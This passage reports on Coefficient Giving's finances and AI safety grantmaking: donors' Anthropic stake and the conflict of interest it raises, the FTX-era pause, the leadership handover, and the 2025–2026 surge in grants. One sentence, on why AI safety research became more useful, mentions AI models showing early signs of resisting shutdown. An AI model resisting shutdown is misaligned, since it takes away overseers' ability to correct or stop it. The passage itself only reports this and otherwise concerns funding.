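But Coefficient Giving's main donors own part of Anthropic. Moskovitz was one of its earliest investors and used to attend its board meetings as a non-voting observer. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes the New York Times, which reported that the stake would probably be worth billions when the company went public. The newspaper also reported Moskovitz's worry that Anthropic, and AI generally, is moving too fast for society to control.

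How much of this belongs to Good Ventures is less certain. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a secondary source, the couple moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Writing on social media, Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, identifies the vehicle as the Good Ventures foundation, puts the stake at more than $7.7 billion, and says it makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. The Times report makes a holding in the billions plausible, but only Bass's word supports his claim about the portfolio.

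He concludes that safety groups funded with this money cannot judge Anthropic independently, including METR, which reviewed the company's risk report in October. That conclusion is too strong, because grantees don't own the shares, and an investor protecting his stake would not be expected to complain publicly about Anthropic's speed, as Moskovitz has. But there is a conflict of interest even if everyone involved behaves well. When a funder's wealth rises with Anthropic's share price and it pays people to propose rules for AI companies, outsiders have good reason to ask whether those rules would hurt Anthropic.

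Coefficient Giving acted on a smaller version of this problem in October 2026. It sometimes supports safety and biosecurity work at for-profit companies by investing in them, which can leave it with shares. It will now donate any such shares immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the purpose is to keep AI policy work credibly independent. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies that Coefficient Giving funds this way.

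The policy is strict about new investments, which are probably small next to the Anthropic stake. It covers shares that Coefficient Giving receives from its own investments from now on, so it does not require Tuna and Moskovitz to give up shares they bought years ago. It also does not deal with donors who work at Anthropic and whose fortunes depend on how governments regulate the company. Berger disclosed in his 2026 letter that his wife had joined the staff of MATS, an AI safety training programme that Coefficient Giving funds, in December 2025.

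Coefficient Giving's largest recent commitment, which has little to do with AI policy, is to charities that GiveWell recommends. The commitment, announced on 30 November 2026 in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026), brought the total promised to these charities to $4.5 billion over three years. That is about as much as the organisation had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give to all causes by the time it changed its name. Reid wrote that the increase was mainly because the couple wanted to spend faster, and that he expected much more money from Good Ventures and other funders in the coming years. Some of that money will presumably come from Anthropic shares.

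New donors will make Coefficient Giving less dependent on one couple's preferences, but they may do less for its financial security. If they are mostly Anthropic staff, their wealth and part of Good Ventures' will rise and fall together. Something similar happened in 2022, when the organisation's available assets fell by about half, largely because Moskovitz's Facebook shares lost value. Late that year the cryptocurrency exchange FTX also collapsed, along with a fund that Open Philanthropy had expected to give tens of billions of dollars to work on catastrophic risks. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient Giving and other likely recipients still have FTX in mind. Some FTX grants were clawed back. Courts would be unlikely to do that to donations of honestly earned Anthropic shares, but a fall in the share price could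 still shrink both sources of money at once.

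## What happened to AI safety grantmaking

The FTX collapse also disrupted the AI grants. Karnofsky, who still ran the catastrophic-risk division, paused most of its new commitments in November 2022, three months before he announced his leave. Technical AI safety grants stayed low for two years, more than tripled in 2025 and kept growing in 2026. Money, staff and AI itself were all changing at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the change in leadership contributed to the slow years or the recovery.

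### The pause and the new bar

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but FTX's Future Fund had supported many of the same groups. The fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. After FTX collapsed, Karnofsky expected the fund's grantees to turn to Open Philanthropy, whose own assets had shrunk. He paused new grants for AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, except urgent ones that seemed very likely to be good enough. He also honoured existing commitments.

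In January 2023 Karnofsky announced that the pause had ended about a month earlier. By then, staff had ranked nearly all the division's grants from the previous 18 months, along with some of FTX's, placing one grant above another if they would choose it over the other. They then worked out how much they could spend each year without running out of money too soon, and set the bar at the matching point in the ranking. Karnofsky guessed that about 55% of the money they had granted in those 18 months would have met the bar. He still expected total spending to hold steady or rise, because so many good projects had lost their other funder.

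### The review of priorities

At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy also began reviewing how Tuna and Moskovitz should divide their money between health and catastrophic risks. The staff concluded that extra money should go to catastrophic risks if they could find good enough grants. Berger explained the reasoning in March 2024.

With fewer assets, the organisation had to raise its bar for funding grants. This eliminates a larger share of health grants because they vary less in how much good they do per dollar. For example, if the bar is 100 units of good per dollar and most health grants score between 100 and 120, raising it to 125 eliminates nearly all of them. If catastrophic-risk grants range from 10 to 1,000, the same change eliminates only the few between 100 and 125.

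FTX's collapse strengthened the case for spending on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give so much that losing it cut the forecast of total funding for these risks by more than half. The staff usually assume that the good done in a field grows with the logarithm of the money spent there. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to 1/*S*, where *S* is total spending, so halving *S* doubles that value. The collapse also allowed the bar for grants to go up, because good projects that FTX would have funded were now available to Open Philanthropy, which could be more selective.

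The surge of interest in AI also mattered. Governments had become more willing to act, few other philanthropists were funding the work, and Berger expected AI to change the world more than he had previously thought. The staff kept the higher bar but aimed to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. In the same period, they cut the annual allocation to GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million and doubled the bar for health grants.

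### Slow spending in 2023 and 2024

Berger wrote that the 2023 expansion was mostly in staff and that grants for catastrophic risks had not yet increased much. That autumn Open Philanthropy advertised more than 20 jobs on these risks, and *New roles on my team* listed three more in technical AI safety. The technical team badly needed people. Cotra had begun making its grants in November 2022, the month of the pause, and for a time nobody else at the organisation worked mainly on technical safety grants.

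*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outside count from the public grants database, found that technical grants fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024. These figures exclude grants for evaluations, which test what AI models can do. The 2024 projection was probably too low. Open Philanthropy later put its total technical grants for that year at $46 million, of which about $25 million went to tests of AI agents. The remaining $21 million or so was about a third of the 2022 figure.

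One objection in the same analysis was that tests may show when dangerous AI arrives without preventing anyone from building it. The worry is fair, but the if-then commitments Karnofsky promoted cannot work without such tests. Berger wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and the US and UK governments were already using some of the tests Open Philanthropy had funded.

Favaloro, who was then setting up a larger technical team, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back. He added that when staff looked for what they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding.

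In March 2025 Berger called the rate of spending "too slow" and said Open Philanthropy was catching up. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. The organisation had also been slow to notice that better AI was making safety research more useful. Once models are capable enough to show early signs of resisting shutdown, for instance, researchers can test predictions about such behaviour and try remedies. Work to protect AI models from theft had suffered as well, because for several years nobody at Open Philanthropy was clearly responsible for it.

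### The growth of 2025 and 2026

The first two rows below are Coefficient Giving's own figures, from Berger's March 2026 letter and Oehlsen's September 2026 update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The third row is the outside count.

| Grants | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | – | – | $46M | $157M | – |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | – | – | $168M | $351M | Over $1B expected |
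| Technical AI safety without evaluations (outside count) | $62M | $43M | $11M (projected) | – | – |

Technical grants grew by 241% in 2025, and the wider total by 109%. If the wider total reaches $1 billion in 2026, it will have grown by another 185%, to about six times its 2024 level. If both rows define technical safety the same way, security and field-building grants rose 59% in 2025, from $122 million to $194 million, and technical research accounted for about three-fifths of that year's increase in the wider total.

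Neither total is described as including AI policy. Biosecurity funding is separate and grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, an outside estimate, puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at $63.6 million in 2024, less than two-fifths of the wider total, probably because it counts much less field-building.

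The wider total counts commitments, and large ones may take years to pay out. In 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. These grants add about $138 million to the 2026 total, but if Coefficient Giving pays them in equal annual instalments, they would add only about $58 million to its payments in each of the first two years. Epoch's annual income from Coefficient Giving would still rise to at least 2.7 times its average over the previous four years.

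The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that aims to expand rigorous research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most of the grants above $20 million that the catastrophic-risk division has ever made date from 2026. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025. A monthly total is a poor measure of the pace of spending, since a few multi-year grants can make up much of the total.

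### Whether the handover slowed AI funding

Berger admits that spending was slow after Karnofsky stepped back, but the handover may not have been the cause. Karnofsky himself had imposed the pause and raised the bar for grants after the assets fell and FTX collapsed, before he went on leave. The division was also short of staff by then, because hiring had lagged far behind the growth in its grants.

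In his Coefficient Giving letter of March 2026, Berger recalled initially doubting that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In each of the previous few years, he had half expected AI progress to slow down. By 2026 he thought continued fast progress was most likely, and that people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted events better than he had. He also noted that expecting a trend to continue because it has continued so far can feed a financial bubble.

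The budget did not follow this scepticism. Berger's old health division faced a higher bar and a smaller allocation to GiveWell, while the catastrophic-risk division was allowed to double its spending. His doubts could still have had subtler effects. Disappointment with earlier technical research resembles his old view that progress on the problem was hard, and he admitted his own "under-investment" in senior hiring. But Cotra and Favaloro had taken AI risk seriously for longer than he had, and the shortage of grantmakers affected their work too.

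The handover could most plausibly have done harm by leaving the division without a permanent head. By 2024 the pause was long over and the assets had recovered half their losses, so lack of money is a poor explanation for that year's grantmaking. The remaining explanations are hiring and judgement, and a chief executive is responsible for both. A permanent head might have noticed sooner that technical research was becoming more useful, or recruited a senior grantmaker.

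Even so, Karnofsky might not have done much better. The staffing problem grew while he was in charge, and he had spent much of his last year or two there writing. A permanent head might also have failed to find a senior outsider for the technical team. Because of the handover, senior people probably gave the AI work somewhat less attention in 2023 and 2024. But the slow start was mostly due to the FTX collapse, the fall in assets and the staff shortage, all of which preceded the handover.

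### What caused the growth

Grants rose fast after Oehlsen took charge of the AI work in March 2025, but part of that year's growth was already under way. Favaloro had planned a call for technical proposals before Oehlsen arrived, and it was open when Berger announced her new role. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* argued that steady progress could soon produce AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. The call covered 21 research directions, and Open Philanthropy aimed to give at least $40 million through it. Open Philanthropy also changed how it approved grants for the call so that the team could move faster. Berger credited the call with helping to bring the year's technical grantmaking to $157 million across more than 200 grants.

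In 2026 Oehlsen and her colleagues went further. They shortened investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman to help set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It made the decision 12 days after the first conversation. Staff also urge strong grantees to plan for higher salaries and more computing power. In September they launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. Claire Zabel, a long-serving grantmaker, had begun building a team in 2025 to work out what to do if AI transforms the world within a few years.

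These changes probably increased how much money staff could give. Oehlsen says staff time is the main limit on what Coefficient Giving can do, so letting each grantmaker finish more grants should raise the total. But when she explains the urgency, she starts with AI progress and the philanthropic money she expects to arrive. She thinks organisations need time to grow before they can use that money well, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

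Donors had also become richer. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reported that Good Ventures' available assets were up about 50% since the end of 2023 and that the foundation wanted to give faster. Seven months later, Coefficient Giving announced an almost sixfold increase in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). It described the increase as a one-off surge and said the main reason was that it expected much more money in future. AI progress was a secondary reason, because there may be less need for health aid later if AI makes the world much richer.

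Health giving is a useful comparison because it had a different head and did not depend on changes in the AI team. The 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations was more than eleven times the $87 million that Open Philanthropy directed to them in 2024, compared with about six times for the wider AI total. Coefficient Giving also lowered the bar for health grants from 2,000 units per dollar to 1,000. Its other health giving grew too, according to *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026).

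The comparison favours health somewhat, because it is easier to give a large sum to GiveWell than to hundreds of AI projects. GiveWell does the research, and much of its money goes to health programmes that can expand quickly. The scale was new even for GiveWell, which committed $418 million in all of 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). AI grants require much more work from Coefficient Giving's own staff, so faster approval matters more for them.

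Coefficient Giving did not plan the 2026 surge far in advance. In his March letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. He said some teams would be building organisations that could absorb large sums in 2027 and 2028, which he preferred to quick growth if he had to choose. By May, AI staff expected to give about $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving explained in July that its forecasts of future funding had changed greatly within a few months because they depended on very volatile assets. It did not name the assets, but they were probably shares in AI companies.

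Greater wealth and faster AI progress were probably the main reasons Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more. The new leaders and their teams deserve more of the credit for turning that wish into AI grants so quickly. Nobody can know how much Karnofsky would have given in the same conditions, but he had argued for years that AI mattered, so he would presumably have wanted to spend more too.

### Lost researchers and scarce grantmakers

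Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, three of the organisation's longest-serving researchers on AI strategy, left in 2025. Cotra had worked on AI research and strategy since 2018, according to 80,000 Hours. Carlsmith had written about what it would mean to solve the alignment problem. Berger was sad to lose them but thought it a good sign that other organisations, such as METR and the research group Forethought, could now support this kind of work.

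That does not fully replace them. Berger also wrote that Coefficient Giving increasingly needed people who could turn big-picture research into plans for grants. For example, a funder who reads a good paper on using AI to do safety research still has to work out whom to fund and how much to give. Rebuilding an internal AI research team was a possible priority for 2026. Hiring is hard partly because some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies.

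Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. It had to close one of its calls for proposals because staff were spending more time helping to create new organisations, which takes far more work per dollar.

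One critic found the shortage hard to believe. He named five established groups that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that another fund gets good results from grantmakers who work for only a month or two. A senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that a group might still want money because it was trying to find other donors, because the extra work fell below the funding bar, or because its circumstances had changed since the last grant. But he admitted that some groups were waiting for staff to investigate them. For those groups the critic is right, and the delay has a downside even if it eventually makes each grant better.

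### Dependence on one funder

If Coefficient Giving rejects an AI safety group, the group has few other funders to turn to. One critic listed many organisations and kinds of research that he believed could no longer get its money, including some well-known ones. Staff reply that they welcome funders who disagree with them, and that some groups do better with other donors. A policy organisation outside the United States, for instance, may be better off without money from Good Ventures.

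Other funders are growing, though from a small base. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, and that the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises wealthy donors, gave $60 million. For 2026 it expects $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. By these figures, which are rough and count some money twice, Coefficient Giving's share of the total would fall from about three quarters to a little over half. Its influence is greater than its share suggests, because it also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give.
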